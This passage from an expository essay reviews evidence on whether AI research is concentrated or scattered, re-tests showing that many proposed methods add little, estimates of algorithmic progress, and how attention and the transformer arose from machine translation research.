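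The fall in the Gini coefficient before 2012 may be partly an artefact of using the same 150 topics for every year. Some of them, such as the language model BERT, did not exist in 1990. Topics with almost no papers raise the coefficient, so it would fall as they appeared, even if researchers were spread no more evenly over the topics that existed at the time. This would not explain the rise after 2012.

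An earlier study, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), dates the turn later. The researchers identified roughly 100,000 AI papers among those posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review. Their program determined the number of topics automatically, and more than 550 remained after they removed those made of stock academic phrases.

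They measured diversity in three ways. The first used entropy and squared shares. The second also accounted for how different the topics are, by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. If a field divides evenly between two topics that rarely appear in the same paper, with a distance of 0.9, the pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. For two near-identical topics with a distance of 0.1, the figure is 0.025. The third measured only how different the topics are, not how large, so a few papers on unusual topics could keep it high.

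On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The third showed a different pattern, with earlier growth. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results when they used another topic model, a wider definition of AI, or a sample with 1,000 papers from each year.

From 2012 to 2017, AI became more concentrated according to one study and more diverse according to the other. Zhou and his co-authors describe their result as consistent with the earlier one, but the two agree only on the later years. The choice of measure could explain some of the disagreement, as the invented example shows. Changes in who used arXiv could explain more. About 94% of the AI papers in the arXiv study date from after 2012, and if vision and language researchers started posting there later than others, the papers on the site would have become more diverse even if the field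 had not. Sampling the same number of papers from each year would not correct for this. Neither study finds that diversity was still growing after 2017.

More recent evidence points towards concentration too. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. The distance between two papers is 0 when they use the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they share no words. The average distance between computer science papers fell in almost a straight line, while physics and mathematics stayed flat. The fall began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. They attribute it to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI.

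However, this study covers all of computer science. If AI takes up a growing part of the discipline, computer science papers will become more alike even if AI papers are as varied as ever. Some of the similarity may also come from layout. In biomedicine, much of an apparent loss of diversity came from standard text about licences and authors' contributions. In computer science, the share of papers following the same five-section order rose from 25% to 55% over the period.

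### Language models after 2022

The data from Zhou and colleagues end in 2021, before ChatGPT. Khanbayov and Kurban cover the next four years. They extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at ACL (language), CVPR (vision) and three general machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Two topics, language models and diffusion models, grew extremely fast. Diffusion models are neural networks that usually generate images by removing noise step by step.

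| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 8,733 | 12,121 | 19,800 |
| Language-model papers | under 340 | 944 | 3,720 |
| Share of all papers | under 4% | 8% | 19% |
| Diffusion-model papers | 128 | 757 | 2,101 |
| Share of all papers | 1.5% | 6% | 11% |

Reinforcement learning grew from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so its share of papers only rose from 5.6% to 6.1%.

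Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that AI research is consolidating around fewer themes. They have a good case at ACL, where the five largest topics take a growing share of papers and older specialties have stagnated. Neural machine translation, for example, peaked at 64 ACL papers in 2019. The case is weaker across the five conferences combined. Language models still account for less than a fifth of the papers, and the number of papers without that keyword almost doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,100 in 2025.

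They do not calculate an overall measure of concentration, and the headline figures are consistent with a wide range of values. Suppose that every paper had only one topic and that language models were the largest topic, with 18.8% of papers. The effective number of topics could then be anywhere from about 5.5, if a few other topics were almost as large, to 28, if the rest were tiny.

Keyword counts also depend on seemingly trivial decisions about which keywords to group together. The figure of 3,720 covers every paper with a keyword containing "language model". The single label "large language models" covers only about 1,296, or less than 7% of all papers in the dataset. The source's own popularity ranking lists "large language model" and "large language models" as separate topics, in first and second place.

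*Paper Espresso* (2026), which also tracks topics in recent AI papers, shows that the same research can look scattered or concentrated depending on how broad the topic labels are. With detailed labels, the entropy stays around 7.9 bits from month to month, which is equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. The project then merges these labels into 15 to 20 broader ones, so the effective number of topics can't exceed 20, and the five largest cover over 56% of the papers.

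A more basic problem is that researchers stop naming a method once everybody uses it. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, "transformer" has grown only modestly as a keyword, though most large language models are transformers. A reader who relied on keywords might mistake the most successful design of the period for a minor one. Similarly, many of the 216 papers labelled "reasoning" in 2025 probably used language models, whether or not they listed them as a keyword. The share of papers that *use* language models must be higher than 19%, and the share that use some kind of neural network is surely much higher still.

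The best-known rival methods still account for few papers. At these conferences in 2025, world models had 40 papers and state space models, an alternative to the transformer, had 42. Each is about 0.2% of the total, though both had roughly quadrupled in a year. These counts suggest that most researchers have not yet followed the prominent people backing different methods, even if sceptics cite those people as evidence of a scattered field.

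The same data give a rough idea of how often a topic takes off. Of 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, only 30 had tripled by 2025, even though the conferences as a whole more than doubled. Federated learning, which trains one model on data that stay on many separate devices, did not triple, but it grew 2.5 times, slightly faster than the conferences. A topic can also stop growing because it has become a routine part of other work, so failing to triple does not show that a topic led nowhere.

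### Whether separate groups use each other's results

Citations show more directly than topic shares whether people in one area use work from the others.

In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 in the language, vision and machine learning communities, using NeurIPS to represent machine learning. For each pair of communities, they divided the number of citations by the number expected if authors chose papers without regard to community. A result of 1 means no preference. For 2022–2024, each community cited itself about twice as often as expected (1.99 for language, 2.12 for vision and 2.26 for machine learning). Vision papers cited language papers at only 0.11 times the expected rate.

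These ratios are easier to judge as percentages. Vision papers make up 30% of the collection, so a ratio of 2.12 means that about 64% of vision papers' citations go to other vision papers. By the same arithmetic, about 32% go to machine learning and 5% to language. Language researchers are more inward-looking, with about 82% of their citations going to their own community. (These percentages are approximate, since the mix of papers varies from year to year, and they leave out citations to anything outside the collection.)

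Language and vision therefore look quite separate, though vision is far from isolated, since a third of its citations go to machine learning. Two communities can also share a method without citing each other. The original transformer paper appeared at NeurIPS, so if a language paper and a vision paper both cite it, the count includes two links to machine learning and none between language and vision.

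This may explain why Khanbayov and Kurban see the boundary between language and vision partly dissolving, while Muntakim and colleagues find the same separation in all three periods they compare. Language-model methods can enter vision research through general machine learning. The change was also still small by 2025, when about 70 of the 2,862 papers at CVPR were on vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text.

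Zhou and colleagues compared the people who write about each pair of topics and found much less overlap than if authors had been shuffled at random, so researchers specialise. But topics such as classification and feature extraction form a core with strong links to the rest of the field. Researchers in distant specialties may share little except these core tools, which could also be true in most other sciences.

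Muntakim and colleagues also used a program to classify how papers relate to one another, and checked a sample by hand. About a third of the links connect a paper to a limitation in earlier work that it addresses, and only 1.5% involve a dispute. Disputes may be even rarer, because more than a third of those in the sample turned out to be doubtful. Most AI researchers today seem to be extending or ignoring one another's work, which is closer to Kuhn's normal science than to the quarrels of early optics.

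In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. They found that five subfields had all come to rely less on their own earlier work and more on other disciplines. This could happen without the subfields growing closer to each other, for example if vision researchers cite more medicine and language researchers cite more psychology.

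### What companies study

Companies account for about 10% of the institutional contributions to the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues collected, ten times their share in other arXiv subjects. To compare company research with the rest, the team repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers from each. The company samples were less diverse on every measure.

Companies concentrated on vision, language, recommendation systems, online advertising and the hardware that deep learning needs. Universities did relatively more work on health, ethics and older methods such as particle swarm optimisation, which searches for a solution by moving many candidates towards the best ones found so far. So companies were narrower in both methods and applications, but an advertising business has obvious reasons, unrelated to general intelligence, to focus on a narrow range of applications.

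The difference is less clear for individual organisations. The team compared companies with other institutions in 18 ways, each time adjusting for how much each one published. Only five of the comparisons showed a clear difference, and companies were the narrower group in all five. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the narrowest institutions in the data.

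Papers with a company author had about 26 citations on average, and other papers about 14. After adjusting for a paper's age, topics and number of institutions, company papers still had roughly twice as many. Klinger and colleagues suspect that companies are steering the field, but say their data can't show it. Other researchers may cite company papers more because companies hire good people and can afford larger experiments. Industry's role also varies by subfield. Li and colleagues found that it was very strong in web search and information retrieval, while collaboration with industry was shrinking in machine learning.

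### Benchmarks and the loss of rival methods

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the concentration to a change in how AI researchers judged success. They used interviews, archives and computational analysis to study the field up to 2021. In their account, AI's early decades had many theories and an "unproductive tribalism" between camps. After the disappointments of the 1980s, the US government pushed researchers towards benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems with a single score, usually accuracy.

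Benchmarks let people with incompatible theories compete on equal terms, and let newcomers contribute without first settling what intelligence is. They also favoured deep learning, which reliably becomes more accurate with more data and computing power, so researchers who used it could nearly always improve a score. Being easier to explain or using less electricity did not raise a method's score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) recounts Koch and Peterson's finding that several rival methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines (which separate categories by finding the widest gap between them), faded quickly after about 2014.

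This history gives the sceptics some support. If rival camps held AI back until the 1980s, and its fastest progress came after researchers agreed on how to measure it, then a scattered field may do worse. However, most of those camps shared one broad approach, symbolic AI.

Koch and Peterson describe the field of 2021 as a monoculture devoted to building ever-larger deep learning models. If that is right, step 1 of the sceptical argument is largely false for methods, however many topics researchers study, and sceptics should, by their own reasoning, find the last decade encouraging.

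### The opposite worry

Many people who accept that AI research has converged think it has converged too much. A later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, grants that the monoculture brought "breakneck progress" but argues that it discouraged people from exploring alternatives with different strengths. A few groups kept working on neural networks when they were unfashionable, and with less variety there may be nobody to do the same for the next unfashionable method. In some models of scientific communities, groups also settle on the worse of two options because they agree too early.

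Klinger and colleagues describe how this could happen even if every researcher behaves sensibly. The popular method has the best software, the largest data sets and the most trained people, so each newcomer gets more done by joining it, which makes it more attractive to the next. Continuing to work on an alternative would benefit everyone later, but the researchers who do so get less done now.

The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on the study, concedes that their case is partly theoretical. Concentration might make research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends. The essay still favours public support for less popular methods, on the principle that investors shouldn't put all their money in one place. That is reasonable advice when nobody knows which method will work, but it doesn't show that AI research is too narrow today. Klinger and colleagues also admit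 that some diversity could be a bad sign, for instance if academics keep using old techniques because they lack the skills or equipment to switch.

Johan Chu and James Evans argued in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that very large fields can get stuck because they produce too many papers for readers and reviewers to judge each one on its merits. Readers and reviewers fall back on work that everyone already knows, so the most-cited papers stay on top and new ideas have trouble getting enough concentrated attention to catch on. At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban counted, the number of papers rose from an average of about seven a day in 2017 to 54 a day in 2025, more than anyone could read.

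Recent AI does not fit this picture of a stuck field very well. Language models and diffusion models grew from a small share of the papers to 30% in only three years (or slightly less, since some papers have both keywords). Benchmarks may explain this, because a striking score attracts attention even when hardly anyone has read the paper. But a method that starts out with poor scores gets no such help, and Chu and Evans's argument may still apply to it. Their measure is also based on which papers scientists cite, and a field could keep citing the same famous papers while its systems improved every year.

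Some critics find AI research too scattered and others find it too narrow, but they are mostly looking at different things. The field covers many topics, and specialists in language rarely cite specialists in vision, but a large and probably growing majority of researchers use neural networks. If a further advance requires something other than neural networks, the critics who find the field too narrow have more reason to worry than those who find it too scattered.

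### What the papers leave out

In a count of papers, a short theoretical note counts as much as a training run that cost millions of dollars. Suppose ten methods have the same number of papers, but one uses 90% of the computing power and the other nine split the rest equally. The effective number of methods is 10 by papers but only about 1.2 by computing power. Scaling is expensive, so a measure based on money or computing power would probably make AI look far more concentrated than any of these studies do.

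Papers are also a poor record of failure. Researchers rarely publish methods that didn't work, and conferences rarely accept them, so there are probably more unproductive directions than appear in papers. Published methods may work less well than the researchers think, and counting papers by topic can't detect this.

The largest gap in these counts is unpublished company research. In 2020 Klinger and colleagues expected the missing work to be mostly applied, and thought including it would have made the field look less diverse. Since then companies have also become more secretive about their main methods. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, did not give the model's size or explain how the company trained it. None of these studies measures how much companies now hold back.

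This secrecy could make AI research look more scattered than it is. Academics who can't afford to train the largest models have good reason to write about something else, and they are free to publish it. If the companies have meanwhile settled on similar methods, the part of the field that has converged most will be the hardest to see. But the companies may instead be working on several very different methods, in which case the published papers understate the spread. Outsiders can learn a little from the finished systems, but they can't tell from a count of papers which of these is true.

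## What happens when proposed methods are tested on equal terms

Researchers can check how many published methods work less well than their inventors believe by testing them under the same conditions as the methods they were meant to replace. Several teams have done this since 2019, and most of the methods they tested offered little or no improvement. These results are some direct evidence for the sceptics' claim that most directions lead nowhere, although most of the tests compare small variants of one approach rather than rival approaches to intelligence.

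### How a method can look better than it is

Researchers compare a new method with an older one, called the baseline, and a badly tuned baseline is easy to beat. Tuning a neural network means finding good values for the many settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves at every step. Suppose a standard method needs 100 hours of training with its usual settings and 50 hours with good ones, while a new method, carefully tuned by its inventors, needs 45. The inventors can report that their method is more than twice as fast, although it is only about 1.1 times as fast as the well-tuned baseline.

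An unequal comparison can make a new method look better than it is. A widely cited 2017 paper on image search claimed huge gains for a new training method, but it tested the method on a newer network than competing methods had used. Before any training with the new method, the newer network scored 48.7% on one set of photographs and the older one scored 41.1%.

Scores also depend on luck. Training and testing both involve random choices, set by a number called the seed, so the same method can get different scores on different runs. If the scores typically vary by about five points, the best of ten runs can be expected to land nearly eight points above the method's average score. Researchers who run a new method ten times, report the best result and run the baseline once will therefore usually see an improvement, even if the new method is no better. They can also mislead themselves by adjusting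 a method until it does well on the test questions, because it may then do worse on new ones.

Finally, an improvement may be real in a small model and disappear in a large one.

### Recommendations, image search and transformers

A recommender system predicts what a person will want to buy, read or watch. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 papers from leading conferences, each proposing a deep learning method for this task. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, because the others lacked working code or usable data. They compared those seven with well-tuned simple methods, such as recommending items similar to ones the person has already chosen. The simple methods often beat six of the seven, and the seventh did not consistently beat an older linear method.

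One of the six was a memory network from 2018, whose inventors had not explained how they tuned the methods they compared it with. The test hid one item that each user had chosen and checked whether it appeared among the top five recommendations. On data from the review site Epinions, the memory network succeeded 42% of the time, while recommending the same popular items to everybody succeeded 54% of the time. On the other two data sets, the memory network trailed the best simple method by only about 1.5 percentage points.

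*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. The researchers concluded that this area had reached "a certain level of stagnation" despite its many papers. Sceptics draw the same conclusion about AI as a whole, and it seems to have been correct for this area.

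Metric learning trains a network to place similar things close together, so that someone can search for products that look like the one in a photograph. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019. Every method used the same network and got 50 rounds of automatic tuning without the test images, and its results were averaged over ten training runs. Papers had often claimed more than double the accuracy of the 2006 method, but in this fair comparison accuracy barely improved over the thirteen years. On photographs of birds, the 2006 method's first result was a correct match 68.1% of the time, and no newer method did better. On cars it scored 81.8%, and the best newer method scored 85.5%.

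Some of the exaggerated claims seem to have come from a single 2016 paper. It implemented the older methods badly, using only a small part of the available information, and later researchers kept citing its low scores instead of running the older methods themselves.

Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 changes to the transformer in a single codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters, and where they could, they kept each modified model about equal to it in either size or amount of calculation. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase. The last group suggests that a method's success can depend on programming details that don't carry over to other codebases.

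The team did not tune each change separately, which may have been unfair to some of them. To see how much this mattered, they tried 25 other configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and the better one had a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the team's code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

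### Newer tests on language models

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) repeated this test with newer ideas. Its baseline already included two of the changes that had helped in 2021, a gated activation function and a simpler way of normalising the numbers inside the network. So a few of the earlier variants had become standard.

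The team trained 19 variants with 1.2 billion parameters each and averaged each variant's scores on 12 sets of questions. (The team counts 20 methods because it includes the baseline.) Six variants beat the baseline by more than its usual variation, six fell below it by more than that, and seven were about the same. But the usual standard of evidence allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each comparison, so the chance of at least one in 19 comparisons is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. When the team raised the standard to allow for this, only two improvements remained. One of them broke down in all three attempts to train it with 3 billion parameters.

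The results are less bleak than the paper's title. The researchers trained seven promising variants to completion at the larger size, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. They had only one baseline run at that size, and if that run was unlucky, every variant would look better than it is. But at the smaller size the baseline typically varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so some of the variants that failed the stricter test probably do help a little.

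Another re-test covered optimisers, the rules that turn the slopes from back-propagation into changes in the weights. Most developers of language models have used one called AdamW, although inventors of rival optimisers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW baseline could double training speed. Many of the claimed gains were therefore available without a new optimiser.

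One study compared AdamW with ten other optimisers in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until further changes stopped helping, then used the results to choose settings for the largest models. They measured speed by calculating how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. None of the other optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast, and this advantage no longer led to better scores on other tasks.

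The ranking depended on the conditions. An optimiser called Muon did best with moderate amounts of data, but two others overtook it when there was more. Rankings also changed during training, so researchers who stopped early could pick the wrong optimiser. A second team, Semenov and colleagues, ranked some of the same optimisers differently, apparently in part because they processed less data at each step. But a small gain can still be worth having. A speed-up of 1.1 times saves about 9% of training data and computing power, and the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used a version of Muon.

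*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined attempts to make small language models better at mathematics. Researchers often tested these models on AIME, an American mathematics competition with only 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points between random seeds, and running the same model on different computers could change the result by up to 8 points.

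The team retested the models with the same software and averaged ten runs for each AIME score. Some of the models had learned to imitate a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, before researchers applied reinforcement learning. Others learned directly from worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning).

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 imitator, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.7% | 22.3% |
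| The same with Open-RS1 reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| The same with DeepScaleR reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion parameters | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| OpenThinker, with supervised fine-tuning | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| OpenThinker2, with supervised fine-tuning | 53.0% | 41.0% |

Most of the gains from adding reinforcement learning to the imitators disappeared, though DeepScaleR was a clear exception. Supervised fine-tuning produced large gains that mostly carried over to the newer questions. Reinforcement learning also helped models that had not yet had such training, though usually less than ordinary instruction training did.

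This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't teach reasoning. The models were small, and the worked solutions for fine-tuning came from larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had used reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning results therefore depended partly on an earlier success with reinforcement learning that the small teams could not reproduce on their own.

None of these re-tests covers a random sample of AI research, so their failure rates can't be averaged into a rate for the whole field. They also don't show whether world models or neurosymbolic AI will work. A transformer variant that adds nothing is an unproductive direction, but a field that produces a hundred such variants may still have settled on the transformer.

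### Why there are so many weak variants

Many published methods can be useless even if every researcher is honest. Suppose researchers try 1,000 variants, of which 50 help. If their tests detect 80% of those 50 and give false positives for 5% of the others, 40 good variants and about 48 useless ones will look successful. If researchers publish only the variants that look successful, more than half of the published methods will be useless.

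Researchers' incentives make weak baselines more likely. Researchers need publications, and a higher score on a well-known benchmark is easy to explain to a reviewer. Tuning their own method helps them get that score, while tuning the baseline takes time and may leave them with nothing to publish. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also mention a shortage of suitable reviewers and a narrow focus on accuracy. They report that researchers sometimes compare a new deep learning method only with earlier deep learning methods, so a method that beat a weak baseline can become the next weak baseline. Reviewers who face several times as many papers as a decade ago are unlikely to rerun the experiments.

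Small variants also take little code and computing time to try. The most successful change in the Tencent test was a single line of code, and each training run at the smaller size took about 16 hours on eight AI chips. A run at 3 billion parameters took about three days on sixteen chips, roughly nine times as much chip time. Inventing a variant takes much less effort and computing time than finding out whether it is still useful in a large model. Nguyen contrasts AI with medicine, where practical and ethical limits prevent researchers from repeatedly changing a treatment to improve a score.

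These incentives would produce many useless variants whether or not the field was advancing, so a large number of them is weak evidence about how close AI is to general intelligence.

### Measuring improvement in methods

If most variants fail, it isn't obvious how AI has improved so much. Larger budgets explain a lot of the improvement, so researchers try to measure the contribution of better methods separately. They usually measure how much computing power is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines a new method's compute-equivalent gain as the computing power the old method needs divided by what the new one needs for the same result. If the old method needs three times as much, the gain is 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also fixes the computing power and measures how much performance rises.

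By 2019, researchers could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computing power than AlexNet needed in 2012.

The usual starting point for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The team analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and began with a standard formula for the loss,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods have the same effect as making N and D larger every year. Computing power is roughly proportional to N × D, so if methods double the effective size of a model in T_N months and the effective data in T_D months, they double the effective computing power in

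T = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

months. With invented values of 20 and 15 months, that would be about 8.6 months. Ho and colleagues' own estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In other words, developers needed about 2.7 times less computing power each year for the same result. Even so, increases in computing power had contributed more to the models' improvement than better methods had.

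Other estimates measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several of them, including one by Erdil and Besiroglu for image recognition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. With those two effects removed, its estimate of the algorithmic gain is about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. It tracks the models that reach a given score with the least training computation so far.

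| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× (1.8–6.4×) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× (1.4–8×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score, cost of running open models | about 3× |
| MIRI | Score on a general index of ability | about 60× |

The last figure depends on the weights its author chose for different levels of ability. It also measures catching up, which is easier than advancing because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes from a range of evidence that the yearly gain is several-fold, and possibly tenfold or more. It adds that "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name because the total includes gains from better training data.

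Efficiency may have improved much more on some tasks than on others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining computation. Estimates from earlier models remained accurate for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but the attainable score in mathematics kept rising.

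### A few large gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions had produced the gains. They started from Ho and colleagues' work, which implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They then replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model needed. For most parts, the increase was less than a factor of two.

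They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older neural network design that processes text one piece at a time. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so some of the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and a few other changes raised the total to about 76 times, which is still roughly 290 times too small.

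Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by arguing that some inventions become more valuable as models grow. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which takes more computing power to reach. If a twofold advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power, it becomes 128-fold after a millionfold increase.

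Extending their measurements to the computing budgets of 2023 gave three main contributions:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with transformers;
- 3.7 times from a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and data;
- 2.6 times from all the improvements that don't depend on scale.

Together these give a gain of about 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms. The transformer accounts for ln 352 / ln 3,360, or about 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

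These percentages are rough. The largest transformers in the team's scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation. Better tuning might have improved the LSTMs. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times below the estimate it was meant to explain. That estimate could be too high, since methods and budgets improved together and their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might lower the estimate about tenfold.

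But the main finding fits the re-tests well. AI could advance quickly even though nearly all the proposed variants of its methods failed, because a few inventions were extremely valuable and almost everyone adopted them.

It also gives the sceptics a better argument than the number of failures does. If most of the gain came from one new design and from ever larger budgets, a smooth upward trend does not mean that researchers are regularly finding better methods. The measured rate of progress can also depend on the baseline. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of ever larger modern models with LSTMs, efficiency seemed to grow by 63% a year. The same models were a constant two times more efficient than ordinary transformers. Progress could therefore slow if budgets stop growing and nobody finds another invention as valuable as the transformer.

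*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms raise ability only if there is enough computing power to use them. It describes the evidence for scale dependence as conclusive, which seems too strong given how far the estimates go beyond the experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements after 2023, and the transformer was not the last large gain. They cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that switching from conventional to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining computation, though reasoning models cost more to run.

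### What small tests can miss

A method that helps only large models may look useless in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even make small models worse and large ones better. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Some of the variants that failed in models with 1.2 billion parameters may therefore be better than they look, and their inventors report benefits in much larger models.

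A method can also lose its advantage at larger scale. The advantage of new optimisers shrank as models grew, and Wen and colleagues predict from fitted curves that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. It is reasonable to defend an untested method by saying that it would work at scale, but the same defence could be made for almost any method that failed.

A method can also be useful in ways other than training efficiency. Some changes that save little computation make training more stable. Others, such as FlashAttention, save time and energy without reducing the number of calculations.

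Researchers can use failed variants to learn why other methods work. In a transformer, attention decides how much weight to give each earlier word. Zhao and colleagues tested two replacements for the usual formula. One scored each word independently and reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points, although the model's loss was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's. The other set below-average weights to zero and gave the best result in the test. The researchers think the second worked because it still lets the model concentrate on a few words. Both results would help someone designing a third formula, but only if the bad one is published.

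## How separate lines of research were combined in current systems

Current AI systems combine methods from separate lines of research. One example is Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, with public weights and a technical report. Its main methods come from research on machine translation, speech recognition, games and human cognition. In 1995, researchers in these areas mostly had no reason to read one another's papers. Tests of single changes to the transformer don't show where the transformer came from or what else a current system contains.

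### Attention

The first neural translation systems used two recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and update a list of numbers after each word. One network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a list of fixed length, and the other, the decoder, wrote the translation from that list. This worked badly for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives the example of an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The French translation started well but ended with "son état de santé", which means "his state of health".

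They solved this by keeping a separate list of numbers for every source word. For each word of the translation, the decoder calculates new weights and takes a weighted average of those lists. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave the most weight to "Area" first and then moved back one word at a time. After about five days of training, the new network scored 26.8 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and the old one scored 17.8. A conventional phrase-based system still scored 33.3, partly because the networks had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language.

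Three years later a team at Google removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, called the result the transformer and gave this formula for attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word, the model uses learned weights to compute three lists of numbers. The query represents what information the word needs, the key what information it offers, and the value the information itself. Q, K and V are tables of these lists for all the words, and d is the length of a key. The calculation has four steps:

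1. Multiply a word's query by another word's key, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives a score for how well the two match.
2. Divide each score by √d.
3. Turn the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total (the softmax), so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Multiply each word's value by its weight and add up the results.

In the sentence "The dog dropped the ball because it was tired", the query for "it" might score 4 with "dog", 2 with "ball" and 0 with "dropped". If d is 4, dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9% (ignoring the other words). The new list of numbers for "it" therefore comes mostly from "dog".

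Dividing by √d matters because scores tend to grow with the length of the lists. If the entries are random with a variance of 1, a typical score is about √d, which is 8 when d is 64. Two scores that differ by 8 give weights of 99.97% and 0.03%. Small adjustments then hardly change the output, so back-propagation gives little guidance on which adjustments to make. After the division, the scores differ by 1, and the weights are 73% and 27%.

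The original transformer ran eight attention calculations side by side in each layer, each with its own learned weights, and then passed every word through a small ordinary network. On English-to-German translation it scored 28.4 BLEU, two points more than the best earlier system, with less than a third of the computation. A recurrent network needs a thousand steps in a row to process a thousand words, whereas attention compares all pairs of words at once, which suits graphics processors. But doubling the number of words quadruples the number of pairs.

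The transformer combined methods from separate lines of research. The shortcuts that carry information past each layer came from image recognition, and the method of splitting words into pieces came from data compression.

### Pretraining

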